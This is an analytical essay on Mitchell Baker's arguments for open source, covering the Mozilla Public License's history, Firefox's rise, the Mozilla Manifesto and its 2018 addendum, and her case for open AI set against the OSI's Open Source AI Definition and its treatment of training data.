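# Mitchell Baker on Open Source, from the Web to AI

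## How open source licences and Firefox formed Baker's argument

Mitchell Baker is an American lawyer and executive who led Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox web browser, for most of its first 25 years. In 1994 she joined the legal department of Netscape, the company whose browser brought the web to the general public. When Netscape decided in 1998 to publish the browser's source code, Baker wrote the licence, and from 1999 she ran the Mozilla project that grew around the code. She later chaired the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation and was twice chief executive of the company it owns, the Mozilla Corporation, from 2005 to 2008 and again from 2020. She gave up that post in February 2024 to concentrate on AI and internet safety, as Brady (2024) reported in *Mozilla names new CEO as it doubles down on data privacy*. A year later Mozilla announced that she was leaving both boards. Her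 work outside Mozilla includes open source software for medical records, which she mentioned in a conference keynote that same month.

Over those years Baker came to argue that open source, combined with an organisation bound to the public interest, keeps a technology under the control of the people who use it. She now applies this argument to AI. Open source software has a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and pass on its source code, the text that programmers write and a machine turns into a running program. An older name for it is free software, where "free" refers to freedom, not price. Baker mostly uses the term FLOSS (free, libre and open source software), which covers the whole movement.

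### What each licence makes a company share

This kind of sharing depends on copyright. Whoever writes a program owns the copyright, and others generally may not copy or change the program without permission. An open source licence gives everyone that permission, usually with conditions. A company that breaks the conditions loses the permission, and any further copying infringes the copyright.

The conditions of an open source licence determine how much sharing results. Suppose a company changes one file in an open source browser, say the one that draws the tabs, and adds a file of its own that copies the user's bookmarks to the company's servers. It then ships the finished program to customers.

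If the browser were under the MIT licence, one of the short licences that universities wrote, the company would not have to publish either file. Almost its only obligation would be to keep the original copyright notice with the program. In *Mitchell Baker* (2019), an interview with the software magazine Increment, Baker summed up licences of this type as permission to do what you want, provided you don't blame the authors and, in some cases, give them credit.

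The GNU General Public License (GPL) is at the other end of the range. Under it, the company must offer its customers the source of the whole combined program, both tabs and bookmarks, under the GPL. The requirement that changed versions stay on the same terms is called copyleft. Baker came across the GPL as a young software lawyer, when clients asked her what it meant for their business. She told Increment that the answer astonished them and that they wanted to know why anybody would do such a thing.

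Under Baker's own licence, the Mozilla Public License (MPL), the company must offer customers the source of the tab file, with its changes, and of the other MPL files it ships. It may keep the source of the bookmark file secret, as long as that file contains only its own code. *The Mozilla Public License*, an article about the 2012 revision, reduces the rule to one question: "does your file include part of an MPL-licensed file?" Mozilla's *MPL 1.1 FAQ* gives the Netscape-branded browser as a well-known example of a product that mixed shared Mozilla files with proprietary ones.

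This design has two limits. Under both the GPL and the MPL, a company must share source code only with people who receive the program, so it can modify a browser for in-house use without sharing the source with anyone else. Under the MPL, a company can also put its best new feature in a new file, add one line to an old file to call it, and publish only that line. The MPL therefore ensures that nobody can make the common core private, but Baker did not design it to ensure that the products people use would be entirely open.

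### The clause Baker remembers giving up

Baker (2010) recalled spending March 1998 "frantically drafting" version 1.0 of the Mozilla Public License, using ideas from the GPL and the MIT, BSD and early Apache licences. Version 1.1 followed in 1999, and the next revision, version 2.0, in January 2012. In *Mozilla Public License Version 2.0 Released*, Baker (2012) described the new text as shorter and more compatible with other projects' licences.

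Licence compatibility matters because without it open source splits into separate bodies of code that can't be combined. Two licences are incompatible when no combined program could satisfy both. The GPL requires the whole program to be under GPL terms, while MPL 1.1 required its files to stay under MPL terms, so a programmer could not simply combine code under the two licences.

In her 2025 keynote at FOSDEM, a free software conference in Brussels, Baker described the patent defence clause in the early Mozilla Public License (MPL), perhaps the first in any open source licence. Anyone who sued over the software lost rights to it. Baker thought that taking away patent rights alone worked well enough between companies but did little for individual programmers, who rarely own patents but do own the copyright in the code they wrote. The clause therefore put copyright at stake as well, which gave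 a lone developer something to withdraw from a company that sued. No other project did this. Baker eventually gave up this protection because she decided that being able to combine code with everyone else's mattered more, and she called the decision painful.

The licence texts do not match that account. Under section 8.2(a) of MPL 1.1, a company that sued a contributor for patent infringement over the contributor's version of the MPL code lost every right that contributor had granted, including copyright. The company could avoid this by dropping the suit or agreeing on a royalty within 60 days. Section 8.2(b) covered patent suits against a contributor over anything else, such as an unrelated program or a piece of hardware. In those cases the company lost only patent rights, but retroactively.

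Mozilla's word-by-word comparison of the two versions shows that version 2.0 drops part (b) but keeps the copyright penalty. Version 2.0 is harsher in one respect, because a company that sues anyone on the claim that MPL code infringes a patent now forfeits the rights granted by every contributor to that code. Previously, it forfeited only the rights granted by the contributor it had sued.

Luis Villa, the lawyer who drafted version 2.0, says this was deliberate. In *For Approval*, a message to a licence review mailing list, Villa (2026) explained that the loss of patent rights is often a "toothless" remedy. A major software company told the drafters it would never ship MPL 2.0 code because of the copyright penalty, and they counted that as a win. Villa and Baker, who should know this clause best, seem to misremember it in opposite ways. Villa remembers the copyright penalty as an addition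 in version 2.0, but part (a) of the old clause already had it.

Mozilla did, however, give up some protection against patent suits, and got compatibility with the Apache licence in return. Mozilla's *Patent Defense Clause*, a page written for the revision, reports that potential contributors had raised concerns about the old clause, and notes that part (b) reached further than its counterparts in the Apache licence and version 3 of the GPL. According to the announcement quoted in *Mozilla Public License Alpha 2*, the narrower draft wording was expected to make the licence Apache-compatible as a side effect. The trade resembles Baker's story in structure, though not in content.

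Baker may also have had an earlier step in mind, though she did not say so. For years before 2012, Mozilla offered its code under three licences at once, the MPL, the GPL and the less restrictive LGPL, to get around the incompatibility. A company that lost its MPL rights by suing could presumably have kept using the code under version 2 of the GPL, which has no such penalty. The developer would then have given up copyright leverage so that code could be combined.

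Whichever step she meant, the gain was large. Markham (2011), who managed Mozilla's licensing changes, listed the major licences in order: MIT, BSD, Apache 2, MPL 2, LGPL 3, GPL 3, AGPL 3. Code under any of these licences could now go into a project under any licence after it in the list. Baker today tells this story as a precedent for the dispute over what "open" should mean for AI models.

### From open code to an open web

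An open source licence determines what programmers may do, but Baker's argument is about everyone else, including people who will never read source code. It therefore needs several steps beyond the licence.

One benefit of public code is that consumer advocates can inspect it, find out whether a browser collects data about its users, and tell the public. But somebody has to read the code, and even then they can read only what the owner has published. Baker has made this last point about Facebook and Google, which contribute a good deal of open source code but keep the code of their main services closed.

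She also credits openness with removing the need for permission. Nobody had to ask the telephone companies before adding voice calls to the internet, and they would surely have refused, since the calls undercut their business. I think this is Baker's most persuasive example, but it mainly illustrates something else.

The early web shows the value of open standards, which are published technical rules that anyone may follow so that different makers' products work together. The web's first boom relied on Netscape's browser, which was closed source until 1998. Baker tends to group open standards and open source under the word "open", but the evidence from the early web is much stronger for open standards.

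Web standards also help new browsers compete. A new browser is useful only if it can show the pages people already visit, and it can do that if those pages follow published standards. This protection weakens as one browser becomes dominant, because web developers can then build for that browser and ignore the standards.

The owner of an open project can still withhold the resources it needs. Baker learned this at AOL, which bought Netscape and became the employer of most of the people working on Mozilla. She reported to managers there while leading a project that served outside volunteers and other companies, and AOL dismissed her in 2001. In *Erase browser history*, a 2023 interview with Patel, she attributed the dismissal to the conflict between the two roles. She kept running the project as a volunteer. By the time AOL shut Netscape's browser division in July 2003, she had helped set up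 the Mozilla Foundation to take the project over.

Baker's answer to this problem is ownership by a nonprofit, the Mozilla Foundation. She told Patel that Mozilla's shareholder wants "maximum public benefit" rather than maximum financial return. The Foundation's board elects the Mozilla Corporation's board every year, and that board picks the chief executive. The Corporation makes Firefox and pays taxes like any other company. Mozilla set it up in 2005 because Firefox had begun to earn money from search engines, and Baker did not want a fight with the US tax authority over how a nonprofit may earn revenue. Decisions are supposed to put the mission first, users second and revenue third. Her example is Mozilla's early work on blocking the trackers that follow people from site to site, which did not maximise its advertising income.

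Under this structure, Mozilla has no shareholders who want to maximise profit, but it still has to pay its staff, and most of the money for that has come from Google. The oversight is also less independent than it looks on the chart. At the time of the interview, Baker chaired the Foundation's board, which elected the board that could replace her as chief executive. She pointed out that a chair has one vote like everyone else, which is fair but doesn't fully answer the concern.

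The last step in Baker's argument concerns the market. At FOSDEM, an audience member asked how to get most users to choose more ethical products. Baker said bluntly that nobody can educate people about every technology they use, when most are trying to pay their bills and keep their children from being bullied. In her view, an industry changes when large numbers of people choose a product for their own reasons. For Baker, that means accepting compromises, and she said that Mozilla had never been "the height of purity".

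### Firefox against Internet Explorer

All this rests on the example of Firefox. Netscape had started with nearly the whole browser market, but Microsoft bundled Internet Explorer with Windows and within a few years held more than 95%. Firefox came out in 2004. It cut Internet Explorer's share from 95% to 55% "in just a few years", according to *Owners, not renters*, a Mozilla strategy post for 2026 that Baker did not write. The post gives neither dates nor a source for these figures. Brady says Firefox held more than 30% of the global market at its peak, a position it has since lost.

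Firefox seems never to have held as much as the forty points Microsoft lost, so other browsers, including Apple's Safari and, from 2008, Google's Chrome, probably took some of that share. Still, a nonprofit with a large volunteer workforce took about a third of the market from the world's richest software company, which very few people expected.

Baker herself attributes much of Firefox's success to Microsoft's neglect of Internet Explorer, not only to openness. Once Microsoft had won the market, it stopped investing in the browser, which got worse and had severe security problems by 2004. The dates also suggest that openness was not enough, since Mozilla's code had been open since 1998 without loosening Microsoft's hold on the market. In 2004, Mozilla finally had a finished product, and Internet Explorer was in bad shape.

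But users also needed a browser to switch to. AOL could have shelved a closed browser in 2003. Because the code was open, the people who cared about it could carry on under a new owner, and volunteers could do work that Mozilla could not have paid for. Baker told Increment that volunteers wrote a good chunk of Firefox's code, staffed all of its testing teams and produced every version in a language other than US English. Mozilla's nonprofit form also mattered, because people kept saying that consumers would never change browsers, and an investor would probably have believed them.

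Openness let Mozilla keep the results of AOL's spending, but the project still needed that money. Baker guesses that AOL spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the browser before Mozilla launched it. It took her 18 months to get AOL to buy the large Sun computers the project used to build and test its releases, which she described as her last fight with the company.

So openness and the nonprofit explain why a good rival still existed in 2004, and Microsoft's neglect explains much of why so many people wanted one. The market shares cannot separate the two causes any further, because there was no otherwise identical closed-source browser to compare Firefox with. Firefox's success therefore supports a narrower claim than Baker's. It shows that an open, publicly minded project can beat a dominant company that has stopped trying to improve its product, but it does not show whether such a project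 can beat one that is still spending heavily on improvements.

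## The Mozilla Manifesto and why Baker added to it in 2018

Baker began writing down what Firefox was for while it was still taking users from Internet Explorer. The result was the Mozilla Manifesto, ten principles for the internet, published in 2007. She saw Firefox's popularity as the way to spread them. In a 2008 review of Mozilla's goals, she said Mozilla wanted 30% of the world's browser use to "embed our values deep in the Internet". Firefox had about 22% at the time.

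### The ten principles and how Baker drafted them

The first two principles describe the internet as an integral part of modern life and a global public resource that must remain open and accessible. Under principles 3 to 5, the internet must enrich individuals' lives, their security and privacy are fundamental, and they must be able to shape the internet and their own experiences on it.

Principles 6 to 8 cover the means: interoperability (different makers' products working together), decentralised participation, free and open source software, and transparent processes run by a community. Principle 9 is that commercial involvement is welcome but profit and public benefit must be balanced, and principle 10 is that enlarging the public benefit is a goal in its own right.

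Markham described the drafting chronology in comments on Mozilla's *Milestone* (2013). In July 2006, the Foundation's board discussed the document and staff saw a draft. People involved felt that explicitly mentioning net neutrality, the rule that network operators must treat all content equally, would politicise the document. Mozilla's draft 0.4, still current that September, included a principle that individuals "are not commodities and must be treated with humanity and respect". By January 2007, the list no longer included that principle and had a new one on the benefits of commercial involvement.

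Baker then put the draft up for public comment (Baker, 2007, *Introducing the Mozilla Manifesto*). One commenter argued that open standards mattered much more to the internet than open source. Baker replied that she wanted both, because published source code gives people a working implementation as well as a rule to follow.

Markham's harder objection was that a principle everyone accepts is hardly worth stating, and he could think of nobody who would oppose principle 3. Baker explained that she was trying to rule out an internet like a giant automated phone system, where nobody can reach a human being. She had kept the wording broad on purpose. "Security" had once meant flaws in code, and a definition that narrow would have missed the criminals who later began tricking people into handing over their passwords. She suggested judging the Manifesto by who worked to advance it rather than by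 who agreed with it.

The manifesto's broad wording could also be misread. Baker had assumed that "security" included privacy, but readers did not take it that way, so Mozilla explicitly added privacy to principle 4 in version 1.0, according to its *Manifesto/1.0 Changes*. In the 2007 discussion, Frank Hecker of the Mozilla Foundation pointed out that some people read principle 2 as opposing any government regulation of content. He doubted that anyone had intended this, but the wording did not rule it out.

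The larger gap was that the principles deal with how people should build and govern the internet, and hardly at all with how they should treat each other on it. Someone who uses an open source program on an interoperable network to harass strangers breaks none of the principles, except perhaps principle 3, which is too general to settle a dispute. The dropped line about humanity and respect would have come closest to filling this gap.

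### The four commitments

Baker was already working on an addition to the manifesto when she spoke at Web Summit, a technology conference. Ingham reported in *The State of the Web* that she said she and her colleagues had imagined the web as a tool for learning and collaboration, but the last few years had shown that it also worked well for inciting violence and manipulating people. She gave the example of Russian operators who ran Facebook pages on both sides of an issue and urged both groups to turn up at the same protest and fight. She thought such harms might move people more than privacy had, since most people say they want privacy but quickly give it up for convenience.

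Mozilla released the addendum, the "Pledge for a Healthy Internet", on 29 March 2018, although Mozilla (2007) now dates the writing to 2017. It left the ten principles in place and committed Mozilla to an internet that:

- includes all the peoples of the earth, whatever their demographic characteristics;
- promotes civil discourse, human dignity and individual expression;
- elevates critical thinking, reasoned argument, shared knowledge and verifiable facts;
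- helps diverse communities work together for the common good.

That month the public had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, held data that a quiz app had collected on tens of millions of Facebook users. Baker (2018) argued in *Backlash against tech companies is a wake-up call*, an article for CNN on the day of the release, that technology is not value-neutral because it embodies the goals of the people who make it. Much of the industry had comfortably assumed that whatever was good for a company was good for society. She told TechRadar that healthy discourse needs tools built with it in mind.

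In 2007 Baker treated openness as the main route to public benefit. By 2018 she accepted that a network's openness would not stop a company from building something harmful on it.

Mozilla was also in a weaker position to do anything about it. Baker acknowledged to the Associated Press that Google's Chrome had beaten Firefox for several years, though she believed Firefox had just regained the technical lead (O'Brien, 2018, *Insider Q&A*). Even a dominant browser would have had limited influence, because a browser can block trackers but can't control which posts Facebook shows first.

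Baker still called competition the easiest and best response, but conceded that it was unlikely because the largest companies were so big. The remaining options were consumer pressure and the law. She expected some of the European Union's new data protection rules to fail, but welcomed them because she thought the alternative was to do nothing and hope.

### Closed platforms on an open network

In a December 2018 essay, Baker explained more fully what had gone wrong. The early web had removed the need for permission to try a new idea, since the internet had no central owner who could refuse it. The platforms that now ran on top of the internet did have such owners, so the need for permission had returned. Outsiders could not inspect the platforms' main products or connect rival services to them without the owner's consent.

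Net neutrality had followed a similar course. Early network operators could not easily tell one kind of traffic from another, so they treated it all alike without a law requiring it. Once the equipment improved, they could charge more for some content or favour their own services, and only regulation could stop them. Net neutrality had seemed too political for the Manifesto in 2006, but Baker now used it as one of her main examples.

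Baker was less sure about the attention economy, the business of holding people's attention to sell advertising. A platform earns more the longer people stay, so its designers have a reason to promote whatever keeps people there. If outrage works best, the platform will spread outrage even if nobody intended it. In the essay, Baker said this "could well be" happening and asked for well-funded research. Five months later, she was firmer, telling Increment that conspiracy, outrage and fear seem to be what keeps people engaged. She mentioned conversations with designers but no studies.

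Baker also described technology as an amplifier of humanity, for good and for ill. This fits awkwardly with her account of the attention economy. If the internet amplifies everything people do, the remedy lies mostly outside technology, and she did call for teaching engineers how their work affects society. But if some companies' systems selectively amplify the worst behaviour, changing those systems should help. Baker allowed for both, since she thought the amplifier could be "tuned" to the worst in people, but she did not estimate how much of the harm came from each.

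Her remedies for the four problems were a mixture:

| Problem | Technical remedy | Legal remedy | Left to consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network operators favour some content | None | Net neutrality rules | None |
| Platforms are closed | Open source code and interoperable services | None specified | Expecting and demanding open products |
| People lack control of their data | Data portability | Data protection laws, as in the EU and Brazil | Choosing products with better privacy |
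| Platforms profit from holding attention | None specified | Possibly a duty to reveal how algorithms work | Pressing platforms to reveal it |

The last row has the least detail, although it is closest to the harms that prompted the addendum. Baker proposed transparency there, which users or the law would enforce.

Data portability means that people can take their data out of one service and use it in another. Baker admitted that full portability was probably very hard, but she answered that free operating systems had also seemed impossible until Linux and other projects showed otherwise. The comparison is encouraging but not very close, because volunteers could write Linux without asking Microsoft, whereas portability needs the cooperation of companies that stand to lose customers by it. Portability can also weaken privacy. The quiz app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal collected data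 about its users' friends through an interface that Facebook had opened to outside developers.

Baker's case for consumer choice relied on the precedent of Firefox. But people can change browsers and still use the same websites, while leaving a social network cuts them off from their friends there unless the old and new networks interoperate. Her best evidence of demand was Facebook Container, a Firefox add-on that limits Facebook's tracking of people on other sites. She told Increment that it was Mozilla's fastest-growing add-on, which suggests that many people wanted protection from Facebook but does not show that they were ready to leave it.

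Baker wrote in the essay that she was not making an "absolutist commitment to openness". She argued that a web without limits or accountability would benefit only the most powerful or the most violent. Her position clearly breaks with the reading of principle 2 that Hecker had noticed in 2007, and it raises the question of who sets the limits.

### The dispute over deplatforming

No one is in charge of an open network, so no one can make it civil or truthful. Someone would have to decide which speech is civil and which facts are verified, and the Manifesto's principles on decentralised participation were meant to avoid that kind of central control. The second commitment has a similar conflict between civility and individual expression, because some expression is not civil.

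The obvious defence is that large platforms differ from the network beneath them. A company that ranks posts already elevates some over others, so asking it to elevate facts gives it no new power. But asking it to do this still endorses a use of that power, and many of Baker's readers objected to that in January 2021.

Two days after the attack on the US Capitol, Baker, by then chief executive again, published Mozilla's short post *We need more than deplatforming* (2021). Deplatforming means removing someone from a service, as social media companies had just done to President Trump. Baker wrote that removing bad actors was not enough. She also called on platforms to reveal who pays for advertisements and whom the ads target, disclose how their algorithms amplify content, work with independent researchers, and turn on by default the tools that "amplify factual voices over disinformation".

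Movieguide's *Mozilla CEO Calls for Increased Censorship* took this as a demand for more censorship. In *Mozilla has dropped the ball*, a message on Mozilla's support forum, a user of well over a decade said they were switching to another browser and asked Mozilla to dismiss Baker. Another user asked who gets to decide who should be removed.

In the post, Baker did not call for more people to lose their accounts, and she asked whether the platforms alone should make such decisions. But she left the question unanswered, and the title made the hostile reading easy. Civil liberties groups addressed it more directly. The Washington Times (2021) reported that an American Civil Liberties Union official warned of the "unchecked power" of companies such as Facebook and Twitter to remove people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, defended the platforms' legal right to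 remove Trump but worried about companies acting as censors. In a passage quoted by GovFresh (2021), it asked for consistent rules, more transparency, and enough competition to give users a choice of editorial policies.

In the 2018 essay, Baker's general answer was that transparency makes accountability possible, while secrecy lets bad actors hide. That works well for three of her four demands, because publishing a list of advertisers or letting researchers study a feed doesn't require anyone to decide what is true.

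The demand about factual voices is different because Facebook's staff would have to choose which sources to promote, and Facebook was one of the companies whose dominance Baker had criticised. The tools evidently existed, since Baker linked the demand to a news report that Facebook had boosted authoritative news sources after the 2020 election and then reversed the change. Disclosure would let outsiders check Facebook's choices, but they couldn't change anything unless they could move to a rival service or a regulator could step in. The competition the EFF called for could provide those rivals, and it fits the Manifesto's principles on decentralisation better than a single default chosen by each large company.

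Baker still held that results matter. In February 2023, she told Patel on The Verge's Decoder podcast that open source "isn't enough" if it creates systems that are violent, misogynistic or racist. She also admitted that Mozilla had at times focused so much on its ideal internet that it lost sight of what people needed from its products.

Baker could not use her licence, the MPL, to enforce the new condition. An open source licence has to allow use for any purpose, so even a harassment site may run on Mozilla's code. Any limit on the harm has to come from the people who build and run the services, or from laws that bind them.

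## Why Baker says AI must be open, and what would count as open

Baker made her fullest case for open AI in her FOSDEM keynote on 2 February 2025. She opened and closed with the claim that "FLOSS must win".

Baker's argument started from the claim that nobody will stop AI, because it is powerful and still in its early stages. She said this to people in the free software movement who want nothing to do with AI, though she did not tell them they were wrong to dislike it. She then recalled an unnamed prominent Silicon Valley figure describing the personal AI he expects everyone to have. It would hear what you hear, remember what you forget, and connect today's conversation with one from last week. Baker called this an external brain and thought it likely and exciting.

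Baker objected to the likely owners of this kind of AI. She argued that it would be closer to people's thinking than social media is, so it must not belong to Microsoft, Google or Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. She concluded that there must be systems that people can inspect, adjust, test, reproduce and own, and that bring some public benefit.

The argument moves rather quickly from ownership to openness. An external brain is so intimate because of its memory of one person's life, and that memory is separate from the model. A company that runs an open model on its own servers and stores the recordings there knows as much about its customers as it would with a closed one. A law could also limit what the owner of a closed model does with the recordings, as laws limit what doctors do with patients' files. Openness matters here mainly because people who can download a model can run it on their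 own machines and keep the memory there. Baker did not spell this out in the keynote, though some of her examples work that way.

It is also unclear what winning would mean. At one point she asked only for "open alternatives", which is much less than dominance. She had told Patel in 2023 that a smaller alternative was fine for Mozilla, since Firefox had changed the web without dominating it. By that standard, open AI would win if it were good and common enough that the big companies had to respond.

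### From a browser feature to Public AI

Two years earlier, in a February 2023 interview with Patel, Baker had discussed AI mainly as a matter of browser competition, and who should own the models did not come up. Microsoft had just built ChatGPT's technology into its Bing search engine and Edge browser. Baker thought an upheaval in the browser market was much more likely than it had been six months before, and she agreed that Firefox would need generative AI "at some level". She was less sure how quickly people would change their habits in places where they spend money and a wrong answer matters.

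Mozilla took up that question in March 2023, when it launched Mozilla.ai, a startup with an initial $30 million. Mozilla said in its announcement, quoted in the blog post *Mozilla.ai* (2023), that it saw a chance to build AI with "a better ownership model". Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation and Moez Draief of the new company wrote in Fortune (2023) that they would begin with tools that add a "trust layer" on top of large language models. The blogger asked why Mozilla, which had laid off most of the team behind its experimental browser engine Servo, did not put Firefox first. The question was fair, because the money would have paid a small engine team for years but was far too little to train a rival to the leading models.

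In *For the sake of our digital future, open source must win*, her essay for Mozilla's 2024 annual report, Baker compared the AI industry with the software industry of the 1990s. In both, a few large companies controlled the technology and newcomers needed a lot of money to enter, which in AI goes largely on computing power. She also called today's AI systems black boxes because outsiders don't know how they reach their decisions. She argued that secrecy had not made people safer online, and she expected it to do more damage in AI.

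Companies mostly build what will make money soon, so even when code is open, some AI that would serve society needs another builder. Baker addressed this on 12 February 2025 in Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a statement on an international meeting whose steering committee she had sat on. She called for Public AI, Mozilla's name for models, data and computing built for public benefit and not only for profit. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey that Baker did not write, describes one example, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that is making speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

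As signs of progress, Baker listed Current AI, a partnership for public interest AI with an initial $400 million; ROOST, a nonprofit that offers open safety tools; and €109 billion for AI computing that President Macron had announced. The three differ a good deal in how public they are. Google is among the backers of Current AI, and Baker did not say who would own the computers funded by the €109 billion.

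Nonprofit ownership doesn't guarantee openness either. OpenAI started as a nonprofit with what Baker called a very lofty goal, and by her account the need for revenue helped make it increasingly closed. This is a hard case for her wider argument. Governments that run national health systems now take part in the open source medical records project she works with, but she told FOSDEM that they were still working out their role in such a community.

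### What Baker wants to bring over from software

Baker thinks some of what people learned from software still applies to generative AI. She described the present as "same, same, only different" and chose tools, community and action as the things to carry forward.

The main tools are definitions and licences. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, keeps the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria that a software licence must meet. Because the whole movement could point to one text, it could explain itself to outsiders, and European lawmakers could use the term in legislation. There was a lot of quarrelling behind that text, with supporters of the Apache licence and supporters of the GPL each wanting everyone to use their licence. Baker counts her compromise over the MPL among the concessions that eventually let these camps combine their code.

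Baker said that many young AI projects are convinced their work must be open but do not know how to run an open project. Some were astonished when strangers first turned up to contribute. One of her examples is a photo storage service that charges two or three dollars a month so that nobody harvests its customers' pictures for training data. She wanted established FLOSS projects to welcome these newcomers, even if the established projects worry more about AI than the newcomers do. She also wanted the projects to work together more closely. She said separate open source projects never made it easy to build a website or prove who you are online, so small businesses went to Facebook for both.

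By action she meant everything from writing code to dealing with regulators. She gave three examples from Mozilla:

- llamafile packs a language model into a single file that runs on the user's own computer, whatever the operating system.
- Common Voice collects recorded speech from volunteers, so that developers can build speech technology for more languages.
- Firefox translates web pages on the user's device and does not need to send the text to a server.

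Baker pointed out that llamafile and Common Voice are not consumer products. If industries change when large numbers of people choose a product, as she believes, only the translation feature could have that effect.

### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

After the keynote, an audience member objected that you can open a model such as Meta's Llama and still not know what is inside, and asked how anyone could then say whether it was open.

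The difficulty comes from how developers make a model. They collect training data, which for a language model is mostly text, and run training code on it. The code adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the text well. To use the finished model, a computer needs only the weights and some code to run them.

In ordinary software, programmers write the source code, and anyone who wants to change the program edits that same code. Nobody wrote an AI model's weights, and nobody can read them like source code, but people who want to adjust the model usually start from them and train it a little further on new examples. People who want to know whether the model learned from a particular book need its training data.

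In October 2024, the OSI published version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition. The Open Source Initiative requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and that its makers provide:

- **Code:** the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data, under licences the OSI approves.
- **Weights:** the weights and other parameters, on terms the OSI approves. It is not yet settled whether anyone can hold copyright in weights, so the OSI avoided the word "licence" here.
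- **Data:** enough information for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". This includes a description of all the data, how the makers selected and processed it, and where to get any part that is public or for sale.

The definition asks only for a description of the data and a list of sources, so makers may withhold the data itself. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* is stricter, saying that makers must share any data that others may freely copy and pass on. The Verge's headline *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* (2024) overstates what the definition requires, while Baker's remark at FOSDEM that open "doesn't include data" leaves out how much makers must disclose about it.

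### Whether the data must be public

Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, argued that the public cannot reproduce the work without the data. Kühn, of the Software Freedom Conservancy, used to tell people that anything the OSI called open source gave them all the rights they deserved, but no longer felt able to say so. Kühn wrote that the OSI refused a stricter rule because it saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet, and that this refusal let the first companies in the field set the standard.

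Access to the training data also allows some research that a description of the data does not. Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) mentions a study of OLMo, a language model from the nonprofit research institute Ai2. Researchers inserted new information into the training data and watched the model memorise and forget it. They needed the full dataset and copies of the model saved during training to do this.

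The OSI's case against requiring developers to release training data is largely legal. Patients may let a hospital train a model on their records but not publish them. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) explains that European law lets developers train on copyrighted works but not redistribute them. Large datasets also inevitably contain some copyrighted material by accident, and under a strict rule a model could lose its open source status if such material were found. The OSI feared that open source AI would end up in a tiny niche while closed rivals trained on everything.

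Sometimes keeping control of the data is the whole purpose. The te reo Māori broadcaster uses a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Kühn complained that the OSI had not involved the novelists, painters and musicians whose work goes into training sets, but this is not clearly a reason to publish the datasets. Many of these artists object to any use of their work, and publication would spread it further. Kühn's ideal, a model trained only on public and freely licensed material, avoids the problem. But Kühn was not sure that this was the only acceptable answer and expected the search for one to take at least a decade.

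The OSI also argues that data is not what people mainly use to modify a model. Volunteers who helped draft the definition rated the code for training and data processing as more important for modification. This is a good argument about modifying a model but a poor one about inspecting it, because an outsider cannot easily check that a description of the data is complete. The obvious test of "substantially equivalent" is to train a second model, which is expensive and may not settle the question if part of the data is secret.

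Mozilla endorsed the definition, as *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024) notes, but Baker's own view is closer to the critics'. She suggested at FOSDEM that the practical test might be whether others can reproduce the system, for which, she added, "you need the data". Speaking for herself rather than for Mozilla, she hoped the 2024 text was only "a moment in time" and that the movement would eventually require more. This view fits her keynote better than the endorsement does, because she had asked for systems that people can reproduce.

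### Llama, DeepSeek and OLMo

Three well-known models show where the line falls:

| | Llama 2 (Meta) | DeepSeek R1 | OLMo (Ai2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Downloadable | Downloadable | Downloadable |
| Permitted use | Restricted | Any purpose | Any purpose |
| Training code | Not published | Partly published | Published |
| Training data | Described only in general terms | Described only in general terms | Published |
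| Meets the definition | No | No | Yes |

Baker credited Llama with an explosion of activity in open source AI, as people got models running on laptops, phones and even the Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer for hobbyists. But Llama doesn't qualify as open, because of its licence as well as its missing parts. For instance, Meta requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Baker wondered whether the movement should treat Meta as an ally, an enemy or something in between.

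Baker described R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released two weeks before the keynote, as having "an MIT license across the board". That is true of the code and weights DeepSeek published, so anyone may use, change and share them. But DeepSeek did not publish its training data or all of its training code, although the OSI noted later in 2025 that it was releasing more of the code. People can run and adjust R1 without asking DeepSeek, which is a large part of what Baker wants for an external brain. They cannot reproduce it, however.

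OLMo was one of five models that passed when volunteers tested the definition, along with Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. All but T5 came from research groups rather than companies with a product to sell. According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland has since trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. This pattern supports the second half of Baker's argument, about organisations bound to the public interest. These groups published their data because it served their purpose, although no licence obliged them to.

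None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's September 2026 survey met the definition, because none came with the information about data that it requires. Somewhat confusingly, Mozilla printed the ten criteria of the older software definition beside this result, and those criteria do not mention data.

Baker defended the 2024 text as a way to stay relevant to what is happening. By that measure the compromise has achieved little so far. The sixteen releases failed even the softer rule, and the five models that passed were all trained on public datasets, so a rule requiring access to the data would have given the same result for all 21. The softer rule may still be useful in fields such as medicine, where nobody can publish the data.

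### One definition or many degrees

Baker wants a single definition that the whole movement can point to, with room for different positions under it. In software, the MIT licence, the MPL and the GPL all meet the Open Source Definition, and she expects a similar spectrum in AI, from people who insist on open data to people who accept the OSI's version. Stefano Maffulli, then head of the OSI, similarly said in 2025 that open source is a threshold that a system either meets or does not, and that Linux and BSD meet it under very different licences.

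Unlike the disagreement among software licences, the dispute over training data is about what the original developers must release for a system to count as open. The licences differ on what people must share when they pass on a changed program, but every open source program comes with its full source code. Tolerance among those who already meet the threshold for openness can't settle where that threshold should be. Baker's compromise over the MPL is also a limited precedent, because it took no source code away from anyone.

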